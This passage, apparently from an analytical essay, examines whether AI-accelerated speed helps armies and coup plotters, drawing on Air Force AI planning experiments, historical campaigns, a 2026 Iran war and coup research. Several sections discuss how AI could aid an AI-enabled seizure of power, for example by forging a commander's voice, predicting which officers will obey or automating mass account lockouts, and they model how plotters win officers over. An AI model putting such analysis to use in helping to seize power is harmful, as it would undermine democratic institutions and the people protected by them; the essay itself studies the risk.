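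The options varied in quality. The general said some were not viable, such as one that chose a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud. Ohlund said the software's error rate was similar to the human one, and that fixing one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from one company's tool from about 70% to more than 90%.

More options also take more work to check. According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 70% were valid, 90 of those 300 would be invalid, and an officer who spent a minute on each solution would need five hours to check all 300. The tools ranked their options, so the officer might check only the first few, but would then be relying on the ranking.

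In September the Air Force asked for whole courses of action, such as a plan for protecting a disabled ship. Henley reported in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, that AI systems produced plans in under a minute, while people typically took about 19 minutes. The best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid 97% of the time, compared with 48% for the human plans. This is the strongest result in the series because the software was both faster and better.

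Ohlund gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately gave people unfamiliar data and problems outside their normal training, under a lot of time pressure. One participant was an airman with two years' training. People and machines received the same roughly 20-page briefing, but the developers of the best tool first cleaned up the data and converted the text into a form their software could use. None of the companies' tools was ready for real operations, and generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's scheme for producing a plan that forces can execute.

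The 97% is also the score of the best tool in the experiment, and neither Henley nor Breaking Defense gives scores for the others. It would be fairer to compare the typical tool with the typical person, or the best tool with the best person. Unfamiliar problems and little time also put the people in the experiment at a disadvantage, but the comparison is still relevant because a surprise attack would impose the same conditions.

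By May 2026 the Air Force was linking separate AI tools that identified what was happening, matched forces to the problem and produced courses of action. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, an officer who took part said his team could now do five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour that one had taken a week earlier. This is one participant's impression, and the Air Force was still analysing its data. The five- or sixfold speedup is also far below the 120-fold figure for a single step, perhaps because the team's time included the work that people still did.

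The Air Force ran another experiment in July 2026. Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, gave no figures for speed or quality, but quoted Ohlund as saying the programme was moving beyond "simple, reactive scenarios" to ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Those problems will test judgement better than simple scenarios do.

The published figures measure how quickly people and machines produced proposals, how many they produced and how good the proposals were. They don't show whether such speed would paralyse an opponent, as Boyd's followers expect. To find out, the Air Force would have to set a team with AI against a team without it and let them fight until one side could no longer function.

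### Faster output and better judgement

Owen Daniels, a defence researcher, thought the enthusiasm for speed was a mistake. He argued in *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI* (2021) that a side can go through its own cycle so quickly that it loses touch with what its opponent is doing, and that it may do better to wait until an action will have the most effect. A plotter who rushes to cut the telephone lines an hour before his troops are ready only warns the government.

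Some of Daniels's technical doubts are out of date. He saw AI's immaturity as a reason to begin with support tasks such as maintenance, but four years later the best DASH tool was producing better battle plans than trained officers. His point about timing still holds. A capable enough AI might also choose the right moment, but its owner would then be winning through good judgement rather than speed.

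The political scientist Jon Lindsay made a different objection in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), that AI's success in business might be a poor guide to how it would perform in combat. In business, AI has many examples to learn from and companies operate under the rule of law, whereas war is rare, unpredictable and lawless. The same reasoning applies to coups, since most countries have few of them and the officers involved change from one to the next.

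Allen and Husain had already offered a partial reply: machines can train in simulators, as they did for Go, in which AI had defeated human players. But Go has exact rules, and a simulator of a coup would need a rule for whether a particular colonel will obey a particular order. The plotters don't know whether the colonel will obey, and the colonel may not know until the order arrives. Language models weaken Lindsay's objection somewhat, because they draw on broad knowledge and do not need thousands of past coups to learn from. They might predict the colonel's response better than the plotters could, but the prediction would still be uncertain.

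Lacey and Daniels also disagree about the role of people. Daniels, citing work by Lindsay and the economist Avi Goldfarb, expected people to remain the most important part of the decision cycle for the foreseeable future, while Lacey expected them to be a fatal delay. They disagree partly about how good AI will become, and on that point the DASH results favour Lacey. But they also disagree about which decisions matter. If a general has decided to hold a bridge, software may well find the best way to do it. Whether the bridge is worth a hundred lives depends on what the general is trying to achieve, and even Lacey leaves that to the commander.

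### When both sides automate

Allen and Husain illustrated their argument with two stories about an attack on an American destroyer. In one, a cyberattack disables the ship's sensors and defences, and a swarm of autonomous weapons wrecks it within minutes. In the other, set in 2027, the ship has its own AI, which stops the cyberattack in microseconds and warns the fleet. The captain launches a defensive swarm, and the ship survives with casualties. Allen and Husain meant to show that a navy needs AI, but the stories also suggest that an attacker's speed paralyses only a defender who has not automated.

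The effect of automation depends on which side automates more, and sooner. In the earlier example, the attacker makes 12 moves, one every two hours, during each of the defender's 24-hour cycles. If AI makes both sides ten times faster, the attacker moves every 12 minutes and the defender needs 2.4 hours, so the attacker still makes 12 moves per cycle. If only the defender gets ten times faster, the attacker makes 1.2 moves per cycle and loses nearly all of his advantage.

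A political system can automate some of its work. Lawyers can use AI to draft a challenge to an unlawful order within minutes of its publication, and court staff can use it to sort filings. But the system cannot follow Lacey's advice and take people out of the loop, because rulings and votes get their authority from the judges and legislators who make them. Plotters have no such limit on their own planning, so automation may well help them more than it helps the institutions they attack.

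It may also produce results that neither side wants. Suppose both bakeries from the earlier example let software set their prices, and each program charges 1% less than the other shop. After 100 changes, the price has fallen to 0.99^100, or about 37%, of its starting level. At one change a day, the owners have more than three months to notice, but at one change a second they have less than two minutes.

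Daniels cites a similar result between states in a 2020 wargame by the research organisation RAND. Decisions at machine speed led to quicker escalation, and the machines were worse than people at responding to signals that the other side wanted to de-escalate. A wargame can show how a crisis might escalate out of control, but it can't show how often that would happen.

Runaway escalation is especially dangerous for someone trying to take over a state because he needs the state to work afterwards. For example, his software might send orders to the treasury's payment system, and the treasury's security software might respond by locking accounts. If his software then tried other accounts, the security software would lock those too. Within a minute, neither he nor anyone else would be able to pay the army he claims to command.

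### Steps that AI shortens and steps it may not

The DASH tests measured work that people do at screens. Most military operations also include work that takes place on roads, at sea or in the air, and faster planning does not speed that up. The total time is

total time = (planning time ÷ speed-up) + time that planning software cannot shorten

Suppose a staff needs 19 minutes to plan an air strike and the aircraft needs two hours to reach the target, so the operation takes 139 minutes. Software that plans 19 times faster cuts the planning to one minute and the whole operation to 121 minutes, a saving of 13%. Even instant planning could not get the total below 120 minutes. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program will run if they speed up only part of it.

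If the action itself is electronic, carrying it out takes very little time, so nearly all of the speed gained from automation remains. Hyperwar is therefore most plausible in cyberattacks and missile defence, the settings that Kallberg, Raska, and Allen and Husain mostly write about.

Governments also do some of their work electronically. Someone who controls the right systems could block thousands of bank accounts, cancel thousands of passwords or send dismissal notices to a whole ministry in about the time it takes to do so for one person. AI could also help plotters follow their opponents' messages, decide the order of their moves and write the instructions. Plotters can do much of their planning slowly and in secret, before anyone has a reason to respond, so AI's speed would help them most after the first move, when the plan starts to go wrong.

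If a loyal unit blocks a bridge on the plotters' route to the capital, AI might give them a new route in one minute instead of 19, but if the detour takes 40 minutes, their troops still have to drive it. When the troops arrive, they have to occupy the buildings and stay there, which requires guards, shifts and meals. Allen and Husain expect autonomous machines to take over from soldiers. Such machines would still have to travel, but they would need only energy and ammunition, and they would not refuse to go.

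Obedience is harder to speed up. Ohlund pointed out that an Air Force battle manager "doesn't have the authority to execute a space or cyber effect", so the AI is meant to prepare good choices for a general who does. This makes the preparation faster, but the general still has to decide.

In a coup, the person who receives an order also has to decide whether the sender has any authority. A colonel whom the plotters tell to arrest the interior minister may call other colonels, check whose tanks are in the street, or claim that his vehicles have broken down and wait until the next day. Sending him the order faster does not shorten this delay. AI could help the plotters predict which colonels will obey, or forge his commander's voice convincingly. The forgery may get him to act at once, but if he calls his commander to check, the plotters will lose his cooperation and expose the plot.

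## Wars fought at high tempo, from France in 1940 to Iran in 2026

Wars test whether speed makes an opponent collapse, which the Air Force's experiments did not. In France in 1940, Iraq in 1991 and 2003, and Iran in 2026, the attackers acted much faster than the defenders and badly damaged their armed forces. The political results varied far more. French parliamentarians ended their republic by a vote. Saddam Hussein ruled Iraq for another 12 years after his army's defeat in 1991. In December 2026, the Islamic Republic still governed Iran, nine months after an air strike killed its leader.

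### The German advance through France

Germany attacked Belgium and the Netherlands on 10 May 1940, and the best French and British divisions moved north to meet the attack. Meanwhile the main German tank force drove through the Ardennes, a region of wooded hills that Allied commanders thought unsuitable for tanks. It crossed the river Meuse at Sedan on 13 May and reached the Channel on 20 May, cutting off the Allied troops in Belgium.

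In *The Blitzkrieg Legend*, first published in German in 1995, the German officer and historian Karl-Heinz Frieser (2013) argued that Germany's victory over France in 1940 was not inevitable and that both sides had sound armies and sound plans. He attributed the victory to better German command, according to HistoryNet's 2006 review of the book. Nearly all the German tanks were inferior to the Allies', but German units usually acted on an order within minutes, while the French rarely did anything in less than two or three days. At that rate, the French had time for about three rounds of decisions between the crossing at Sedan and the German arrival at the Channel.

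The Germans had at least 12 times as many trained radio operators. Their commanders also told subordinates what to achieve and left the method to them, so an officer who saw an opening could use it without asking. Erwin Rommel, then a divisional commander, switched off his radios one night so that nobody could recall him, and drove his tanks through a French division camped with its vehicles lined up along the road. The division still had its vehicles and men but could not use them, which is what Boyd meant by paralysis.

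The French had slowed themselves down before the Germans did anything to confuse them. When General Maxime Weygand took over the French command, his headquarters had a single telephone, and the switchboard operator went to lunch from noon until two. Critics of Boyd suspected that fast armies look brilliant partly because their opponents are slow, and the French example supports that suspicion.

The Germans were also lucky. Frieser calls their plan a gamble, and HistoryNet's reviewer thinks that even a decent Allied performance should have stopped it. *Blitzkrieg*, a New York Journal of Books review of a later history of the campaign, describes a plan that depended largely on the Allies reacting exactly as the Germans expected, which they did. Hitler then halted his tanks short of Dunkirk, and hundreds of thousands of Allied soldiers escaped by sea. The campaign is still a good case for the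 theory, because the French army depended on a slow central command, had to respond to the breakthrough, and could achieve little by responding once the tanks had reached the coast.

### The vote of 10 July 1940

The French government left Paris on 10 June, four days before German troops entered the city. Some ministers wanted an armistice, while others wanted to fight on from French North Africa. The prime minister, Paul Reynaud, resigned on 16 June. His deputy, Marshal Philippe Pétain, an 84-year-old hero of the First World War, lawfully replaced him and asked Germany for terms. The fighting stopped on 25 June.

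On 10 July the two houses of parliament met together in Vichy and voted by 569 to 80 to give Pétain's government full powers to draw up a new constitution. The next day Pétain made himself head of state and sent parliament home.

Tempo helps explain how France reached that point. A six-week defeat left the government little time to organise a move to North Africa. It also made the Republic's leaders look unfit to govern, much as Boyd expected a quick collapse to do.

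Tempo explains less about the vote itself. The fighting had stopped 15 days earlier, and members knew what Pétain was asking for. The defeat had scattered some of them, but about 670 of roughly 850 took part. If all 180 absentees had come and voted no, the motion would still have passed by 569 to 260.

Many members were frightened. German troops held the north and were about 50 kilometres from Vichy. Léon Blum, a Socialist former prime minister who voted no, later recalled that his colleagues feared those troops, French soldiers stationed nearby and fascist gangs in the streets. People who vote under that kind of threat are not confused about their situation.

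Old political divisions mattered too. Much of the French right had despised the Republic long before the war, and riots in February 1934 had brought down a government. Pierre Laval, the former prime minister who steered the motion through, argued that parliamentary democracy had lost the war and had to end. But many Socialists also voted yes, so hostility to the Republic cannot fully explain the vote. Some members trusted Pétain, or believed that a beaten country needed one strong figure to deal with the Germans.

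Most of the Dutch army surrendered within five days, far sooner than the French, but the queen and her ministers went to London and stayed in the war. A faster military defeat therefore did not produce a more complete political surrender. In France, the men who wanted to stop fighting won control of the government, then used its lawful authority to ask parliament for the remaining powers.

### Iraq in 1991: a beaten army and a surviving regime

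Coalition aircraft attacked Iraq's leaders, communications, power stations and air defences together from the first night of the 1991 war, so the campaign was close to a trial of Warden's parallel attack. Bloomgarden and Conetta (1994) reviewed the results in *Air Power Promises and Modernization Trends after Operation Desert Storm*, drawing on the Gulf War Air Power Survey, a large study commissioned by the US Air Force. The bombing cut Iraq's electricity generation by 88% and its oil refining by 90%, but the survey found that this had no immediate military significance. Strikes on leaders and communications were very disruptive but did not destabilise the regime or completely cut it off from its army.

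The army in and around Kuwait suffered much more. Before the ground war began, air attacks had destroyed 39% of its tanks and 47% of its artillery and broken its soldiers' morale. Coalition ground forces then drove it out of Kuwait in about 100 hours.

In March, Shia Iraqis in the south and Kurds in the north rose against Saddam. He still had much of the Republican Guard, his best-equipped troops. When the ground war began, its units had, on average, at least 75% of their combat capability, and many escaped from Kuwait still able to fight. Bloomgarden and Conetta think that the units' escape doomed the rebellions.

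Warden wanted aircraft to bypass the armed forces and strike the leadership. But Iraq's Republican Guard also protected the leadership from other Iraqis, so an attacker who wanted the regime to fall had good reason to strike the Guard first. The units that matter most in a coup may also be the few that a ruler trusts to fire on his own people.

The campaign also shows that a fast attack can damage things the attacker wants to keep, which would be a problem for anyone who seized a country this way and then had to govern it. Planners had chosen aiming points at Iraq's power stations to limit long-term damage. Pilots did not keep to them, partly because commanders had sent them against most of the 25 major stations starting in the hectic first week. After the war, a team from the Harvard School of Public Health estimated that 70,000 to 90,000 civilians had died, mainly because there was no electricity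 to purify water and treat sewage.

Saddam's survival counts against the idea that a regime will fall by itself once an attacker has struck its vital points simultaneously. It does not show that the coalition failed, because the coalition's declared aim was to free Kuwait and it chose not to march on Baghdad.

### Iraq in 2003: a quick fall without control

Twelve years later the United States did set out to remove Saddam. It began on 20 March 2003 with a decapitation strike on a farm near Baghdad where intelligence officers thought he was staying. They were wrong, and he survived. American troops took central Baghdad on 9 April, less than three weeks later. By then Saddam had fled, his ministers had stopped giving orders and most of his army had gone home.

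Iraq's armed forces and government had collapsed, as the theory predicts, but the United States had not gained control of the country. Crowds looted ministries and hospitals while American soldiers watched, because there were too few soldiers to stop the looting and many had no orders to try. In May the American occupation authority barred senior members of Saddam's party from public jobs and dissolved the army. An insurgency grew over the following months, and American troops stayed until the end of 2011.

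The reviewer for HistoryNet sees the invasion as a descendant of the 1940 campaign, with small, elite forces moving quickly to get inside an opponent's decision cycle, and with a very troubled aftermath. The small size of the force contributed to both the speed and the troubled aftermath. A small army needs less fuel and fewer roads and can start sooner, but policing a country of about 25 million people takes far more soldiers. In February 2003 the army's chief of staff, Eric Shinseki, told a Senate committee that an occupation might need several hundred thousand soldiers.

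Tempo was not the only cause of the disorder. The occupation authority chose to dissolve the army, and a slow invader could have made the same mistake. But the fourth of the five conditions is that the attacker does not need the cooperation of the people being outrun, and the 2003 invasion of Iraq clearly did not meet it. The Americans needed Iraqi police officers, clerks and engineers to come to work, but the fast advance had driven these workers from their offices without giving them a reason to return.

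### Iran in 2026: the pace of the attack

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The New Arab's *How AI is transforming how the war on Iran is being fought* (2026) gives an estimate of 900 strikes in the first 12 hours, or 75 an hour. They included the Israeli missiles that killed Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader since 1989. American forces alone hit more than 1,000 targets in the first day, which RTÉ reported was about twice the scale of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003.

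By the eleventh day the Americans had carried out about 5,500 strikes, according to Harding's *AI at war in Iran*. Their commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said that AI had cut tasks that once took hours or days to seconds, and that people still made every final decision to strike. Craig Jones, who studies military targeting at Newcastle University, told Angelo (*Trump's strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars*, 2026) that an attack of this speed and volume would have been impossible or almost impossible without AI.

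But much of the preparation was slow. General Dan Caine, the most senior American officer, called the first day's attack the product of months and in some cases years of planning, according to IANS's *US reveals scale of multi-domain Iran strikes*. The pace of the strikes fits this description, since it was highest while the Americans still had a prepared list of targets to work through. If each target on the first day counts as one strike, they averaged about 450 strikes a day over the next ten days, less than half the opening rate.

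Planning and quick reactions both contributed to Khamenei's death. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Israel targets Iran's leaders with lethal expertise using new AI platform* reported that Israeli spies had watched his almost weekly meetings with his closest advisers for much of the previous year. A new AI system searched data from hacked street cameras, payment systems and phones for clues to leaders' movements. When the Israelis learned that a meeting planned for the evening of 28 February had been moved to that morning, they attacked earlier than planned. Khamenei and his advisers also helped them by meeting above ground in central Tehran when an attack was plainly likely, a mistake the Israelis could not explain.

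The attackers made mistakes as well. A cruise missile hit a primary school in Minab and killed 165 people, 110 of them schoolgirls. The building had once been part of a military base, so the attackers may have relied on old data, but in March neither Harding nor the experts he interviewed could tell whether AI had played any part. A strike like that can turn people against an attacker even if they hate their own government.

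### Who governed after Khamenei

Iran's constitution provides for the supreme leader's death. On 1 March, the day after the strike, a council of the president, the chief justice and a senior cleric took over his duties. The Assembly of Experts, a body of 88 clerics, chooses the permanent successor. Israel bombed the assembly's headquarters in Qom to stop it from meeting, but its members met online. By 8 March they had chosen Khamenei's son Mojtaba, whom the opening strike had badly injured.

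Israel continued to kill leaders. By its military's count, more than 250 senior officials had died by late March. President Trump said that the United States and Israel had killed Iran's leaders and then the people who met to replace them, and he declared that the regime had changed because its leaders were different. Israeli officials, however, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the regime was battered but stable, and the newspaper reported that more militant subordinates had often replaced the dead.

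Iran's armed forces lost their most senior commanders and most of their air defences, but they kept firing missiles and drones at countries across the region and made the Strait of Hormuz, a major route for the world's oil, unsafe for shipping. *Tehran is a Different Beast Now* (Bucy, 2026) reports that the White House had expected the war to last only a few weeks. The two governments signed a memorandum in June meant to end it, but the fighting started again.

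In July, Chatham House's *The wishful thinking behind the war with Iran* (2026) judged that the regime had not collapsed and that there was little evidence it soon would. Its institutions held together, its leaders were disciplined and its security forces could still suppress dissent. The war might have strengthened some of the institutions that the attackers meant to weaken.

Other observers saw more weakness. *With war likely over, Iranian rulers must face demands* (Hafezi and McDowall, 2026) described rulers who had survived the bombing but now faced an impoverished and angry population. In *The Islamic Republic Is Weaker Than It Wants The World To Believe*, Zineb Riboua of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, told Raufoglu that growing repression showed weakness rather than confidence. She may be right, and the regime may yet fall, but it would have failed slowly under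 economic and political pressure, whereas tempo is supposed to cause rapid collapse.

By early December, Mojtaba Khamenei still had not appeared in public and was communicating through written messages and deputies. Even so, he was consolidating power, according to Azizi's *Tehran Games* (2026). In August he had put Mohsen Rezaei, a former commander of the Revolutionary Guards, Iran's most powerful military force, in charge of the council that runs national security policy. Rezaei said the Strait of Hormuz would stay closed until Washington met seven conditions, including an end to its naval blockade. American officials said the shipping lanes were open and that they had guided more than 4,000 vessels out of the Gulf, as Inquisitr's *Iran says all 7 conditions must be met before Hormuz reopens* (2026) reported.

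Bucy, a former CIA analyst, thinks the killings moved power towards military hardliners and removed the elder Khamenei's natural caution. The new rulers were no readier to give in than their predecessors.

### Dispersed authority and prepared succession

Iran had expected an attack of this kind. In 2005 a Revolutionary Guards research centre formalised what its planners called "mosaic defence", a decentralised command structure designed to survive the loss of senior leaders. Shuker and Milburn (2026), in *Outgunned, But Not Outplayed*, compare it to the American army's practice of telling subordinates the aim and letting them decide how to achieve it. The German army did much the same in 1940 to attack faster. In Iran it helped the defenders, because a missile commander who already knows what to do can act without orders if headquarters is destroyed.

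This removes the first of the five conditions for collapse, a single decision centre on which everything else depends. Shuker and Milburn reason backwards from a known outcome, so they cannot show exactly how much the doctrine contributed. But the Iranians kept firing after most of their top commanders had died, which would have been hard if every launch had needed approval from Tehran.

Prepared succession works differently, by limiting how long a post stays empty. If attackers kill leaders at a steady rate, then on average

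vacant posts = leaders killed per day × days needed to replace each one

Israel's figure of 250 deaths in about four weeks comes to roughly nine a day. If a deputy replaces each dead official within a day, about nine posts will be empty at any time, which a large state can manage. If each replacement takes ten days, the same rate of killing will leave about 90 posts empty, and whole departments may stop working. This calculation leaves out what the dead officials knew, though, and a deputy who takes over the next day may not know what his predecessor had promised to whom.

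Dispersal and succession also don't fully explain why the Islamic republic survived. The United States and Israel had no army on its way to Tehran, so nobody was ready to take over the ministries while their leaders were dead or in hiding. According to Al-Monitor's *Iran war leaves Islamic republic intact and opponents divided* (2026), Trump had said the war would pave the way for Iranians to rise up. But the protests he hoped to revive had peaked in January, before the war, and the security forces had brutally suppressed them. If the bombing had begun while crowds were still in the streets, the war might have ended differently.

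### What killing leaders has achieved elsewhere

Iran is not unusual in surviving decapitation. *Why Decapitation Doesn't Necessarily Defeat a Regime* (Yeganeh, 2026) applies an argument from *Bombing to Win*, the political scientist Robert Pape's study of air power. Modern war is too complex for anyone to direct moment by moment from the capital, so even dictators have to leave many decisions to commanders in the field. Stalin set up a supreme command with wide powers to intervene, but it was of limited use without timely information, so he sent its representatives to the front to make decisions there.

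Yeganeh adds that a dead leader's successor may not want to give in, and that a coup or an uprising needs organised people who are ready to act. An American drone killed the Taliban's leader, Akhtar Mansour, in 2016, but the movement replaced him and retook Afghanistan in 2021. Al-Qaeda also continued after American forces killed Osama bin Laden in 2011. These examples are weaker evidence about governments, because an insurgent group can hide and wait, while a government has to keep paying salaries and running courts in public.

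Venezuela had the opposite result. After the United States removed President Nicolás Maduro, his successor, Delcy Rodríguez, put up only token resistance to American demands. The Venezuelan state did not collapse either, but its new leader judged the consequences of resisting too severe. Yeganeh's examples are too few, and too deliberately chosen, to show how often decapitation succeeds, but they suggest that the result depends heavily on who takes over and what that person wants.

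Iran's constitutional succession worked against Israel because it produced leaders who opposed Israel. In a coup, however, a plotter inside the government may be next in line. If a vice-president arranges the president's death, the same kind of procedure will put the plotter in office, and quick succession will help him.

### From foreign attack to seizure at home

These wars cannot isolate the effect of speed, because in each of them the faster side was also stronger, or at least much better commanded. Foreign occupation of the capital fits the political outcomes better than tempo does. The regimes fell in France and in Iraq in 2003, where foreign soldiers occupied the capital, but survived in Iraq in 1991 and in Iran, where they did not. Four cases are too few to prove a rule, but they do not support the idea that tempo alone brings down a government.

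Foreign attackers also risk rallying people behind the government, which domestic plotters may avoid. Chatham House argues that outside intervention lets an authoritarian regime present itself as the defender of the nation, and that opposition groups hesitate to mobilise while their country is under attack. In Iran, fear of the bombs and of the security forces would also have kept people at home, so it is hard to say how much patriotism contributed to the lack of protest. But people who would support their government against foreign bombers might not support it against their own generals, particularly if they already wanted the government gone. The Iranian regime's survival may therefore make governments look safer from a fast domestic seizure of power than they are.

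A domestic seizure of power can also rally citizens to defend an elected government against soldiers, or a constitution against a president. But they first have to recognise that a seizure is under way, and a minister's televised announcement of a temporary emergency is much harder to recognise as an attack than a missile strike is.

Someone seizing power from within also starts with offices and a chain of command. Israel had to hack cameras to find Iran's leaders, whereas a president who wants to detain his own ministers can call them to a meeting. His orders reach army units through the usual channels and people. Mosaic defence worked in Iran because scattered commanders agreed about who the enemy was. In a self-coup, a lawful commander-in-chief might order such commanders to act against a lawful parliament, and a unit that has learned to act on its leader's broad intentions could carry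 out those orders very efficiently.

Dispersed authority protects a political system from an insider only if some of the people who hold it are willing to refuse him. Courts and regional governments may be more independent in this respect than army units under a single commander. Pétain was already prime minister when he asked the French parliament for full powers, and most of its members granted them, so he did not have to defeat it or cut its telephone lines.

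## Research on coups: why speed helps a seizure

Pétain could wait two weeks after the fighting stopped, because most members of parliament were prepared to vote for him. Plotters without that kind of support usually try to act fast, and most writers on coups think they are right to. Boyd wanted speed in order to confuse an enemy's commanders, but plotters need the rest of the army to stay in its barracks and then take orders from a new government. A quick success can persuade soldiers to do this, because they usually want to be on the winning side.

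### Leaving opponents no time to combine

In *Coup d'État* (1931), the Italian journalist Curzio Malaparte treated the seizure of power as a problem of technique and compared eight cases. His main example was the Bolshevik rising in Petrograd in October 1917. He credits the strategy to Lenin and the tactics to Leon Trotsky in an extract that Clark reprinted in *Curzio Malaparte* (2010). In his account, small trained squads took over the services the government needed to function while the ministers guarded their offices. He thought the same technique could work in almost any country, whatever its people wanted.

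Trotsky rejected Malaparte's praise and called him a "fascist theoretician". In his own history of the revolution, he argued that a conspiracy could take power only as the organised part of a mass movement. Trotsky had an obvious interest in making the rising look popular. But most of the Petrograd garrison had agreed to follow a Bolshevik-led committee before the rising began, so the city's soldiers had largely decided not to stop the squads.

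In another of Malaparte's cases, the faster side lost. In March 1920, troops supporting Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist official, took Berlin so quickly that the police guarding the government district surrendered. In the chapter published by Tikhanov Library as *Wolfgang Kapp*, the German chancellor, Gustav Bauer, reasons that the new government's weakest point is its control of the state's machinery, and that stopping this machinery would bring the government down. A general strike stopped the machinery, and Kapp gave up within days.

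In *Coup d'État* (2016), a revised edition of his 1968 handbook, the American strategist Edward Luttwak explained more fully why speed matters. When a coup begins, most of the people who could stop it do nothing. Some wait because they don't know who the plotters are and might agree with them. Others would resist but need time to gather their forces. If the coup stalls, the plotters' politics become known, which gives those who dislike them a reason to act, and the resisters' forces arrive.

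Luttwak wanted the parts of a coup to happen almost simultaneously, mainly so that it would be over before bystanders had chosen a side. This resembles Warden's parallel attack, although Warden's aim was to disable an enemy before it could make repairs.

He did not think this would work everywhere. According to Kirkus Reviews' review of the handbook, *Coup d'Etat*, he looked for a poor country with a centralised government, few people active in politics and little foreign control. A centralised government is close to the single decision centre that the first condition for collapse requires. In a country with hundreds of independent officials, judges and party leaders, plotters would have to finish before far more people had time to unite against them.

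### Soldiers who want to be on the winning side

In the preface to the revised edition, Luttwak describes guns in a coup as "an aid to persuasion". The political scientist Naunihal Singh, in *Seizing Power* (2014), made persuasion the centre of his theory. He studied coup attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2000, and examined seven in Ghana and one in the Soviet Union in detail.

Most of the Ghanaian officers whom Singh interviewed said that they had joined the side more likely to win, to look after themselves and their soldiers, and that their political beliefs had had little to do with the choice. Singh therefore rejected the idea that coups are like elections, with officers supporting the side they agree with (Orbach, 2017, *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*). Both sides in a coup also want to rule the country rather than ruin it in a civil war, so they are reluctant to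 use much force and often give up when events turn against them. For this reason, Singh also rejected the idea that coups are like battles, which the stronger or more skilful side usually wins, as Luttwak roughly held.

Officers interviewed years after a coup may prefer to say they were protecting their men, so the interviews probably understate political motives. Still, the officers had good reason to care who won, since they could lose their careers or their lives if they backed the wrong side.

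Singh concluded that a coup is a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what they expect the others to do. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* explains that success therefore depends on convincing others that the coup will succeed. Singh called this "making a fact", according to a review in Australian Outlook.

In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, describes two stable situations. Before a coup, soldiers may hate the government but obey it because they expect other soldiers to arrest anyone who rebels. After a successful coup, they may dislike the new rulers but obey them for the same reason. If nobody speaks out during the change, each officer may take the others' silence for support, even if they are all silent out of fear. A minority can therefore win because the people who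 oppose it don't know they are the majority.

### The 80% threshold

A small calculation shows how this works. Suppose that backing the winner is worth 1 to an officer, backing the loser costs him 4, and staying out is worth 0. If he thinks the coup has a probability *p* of succeeding, then

value of joining = (*p* × 1) − ((1 − *p*) × 4) = 5*p* − 4

This is positive only if *p* is greater than 0.8, so he joins only if he thinks the coup has a better than 80% chance of succeeding. At 70%, he thinks the plotters will probably win but still stays out.

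If an officer deciding whether to fight for the government also gains 1 by backing the winner and loses 4 by backing the loser, he will resist only if he gives the coup less than a 20% chance of success. Between 20% and 80%, everyone does best by staying out. The plotters can therefore remove most resistance long before anyone wants to join them. If they raise the officers' estimate from 15% to 25%, loyal units will stay in their barracks, and a small force may be able to hold the capital without a fight.

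Suppose the officers begin the night believing the coup has a 40% chance of success, or odds of 2 to 3. They then hear the plotters announce victory on national radio and see no sign of fighting. If this happens nine times as often in coups that succeed as in coups that fail, the odds rise to 6 to 1, or about 86%, and the officers join.

Now suppose that a respected general publicly refuses to take part, and that such refusals are four times as common in coups that fail as in coups that succeed. The odds of success drop to 1.5 to 1, or 60%, and any officer who has not yet joined will stay out.

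The order of the two events matters. If the general refuses before the broadcast, the odds fall from 2:3 (40%) to 1:6 (about 14%), and officers begin to defend the government. A later broadcast would bring the estimate back to 60% if nothing else had changed, but by then other officers can see loyal units in the streets. Speed helps the plotters because it lets them show a success before anyone refuses.

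The radio announcement may not help enough if the officers begin with a low estimate. If they begin at 5%, the same announcement raises their estimate only to about 32%, at which point loyal officers stop resisting but nobody joins. In the model in *Coordination, Learning, and Coups*, officers who have seen a government survive one attempt know that it is fairly strong. They may then never rebel, however unhappy they become, because each expects that nobody else will.

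### When beliefs matter more than odds

Orbach, a historian of coups in Germany and Japan, thought Singh was wrong to dismiss ideology. He pointed out that seven of Singh's eight detailed cases came from one country and that the data began in 1950, which left out many European and East Asian coups.

His best counterexample is the Tokyo rebellion of February 1936, in which junior officers leading more than a thousand soldiers killed several political and military leaders and occupied much of the city centre. In the first hours, senior officers who sympathised with the rebels were in the stronger position, and some undecided officers seemed to think the rebels would win. Then the emperor ordered the army to put the rebellion down. Officers who regarded him as divine could not defy him, and the rebellion ended within days.

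The game can include beliefs of this kind. If an officer dislikes the government so much that a successful coup is worth 2 to him instead of 1, his threshold falls from 80% to about 67%. If he dislikes the plotters and their victory is worth only 0.5, it rises to about 89%. These changes are modest because the fear of losing still dominates, which may explain why Ghanaian officers thought that politics hardly mattered. But if disobeying the emperor costs an officer 10 whichever side wins, he will not join even a coup that is certain to succeed, so fast, visible success has no effect on him.

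Some soldiers also have a reason to resist regardless of what they expect to happen. In *Preventing Coups d'état* (2018), Erica De Bruin studied governments that balance the army with other armed forces, such as a presidential guard. She found that coups against these governments were less likely to succeed, mainly because some soldiers had an incentive to resist rather than because plotters found it harder to coordinate.

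A guard may lose his post or his life if the president falls, even if he stays out of the fight. In that case, he loses 4 if the coup succeeds, whether or not he resists, but gains 1 if he resists and the coup fails. He does better by resisting unless he is certain that the plotters will win. Singh's theory explains why most of an army might wait, but a few hundred guards in this position may be enough to keep the coup from looking like an easy victory.

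### Generals, colonels and young soldiers

Singh found that higher-ranking plotters were more likely to succeed, which supports his account. *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) describes the three levels of rank he compared. Generals usually lead coups from the top; majors and colonels, who command the fighting units, lead those from the middle; and captains, lieutenants and ordinary soldiers lead those from the bottom.

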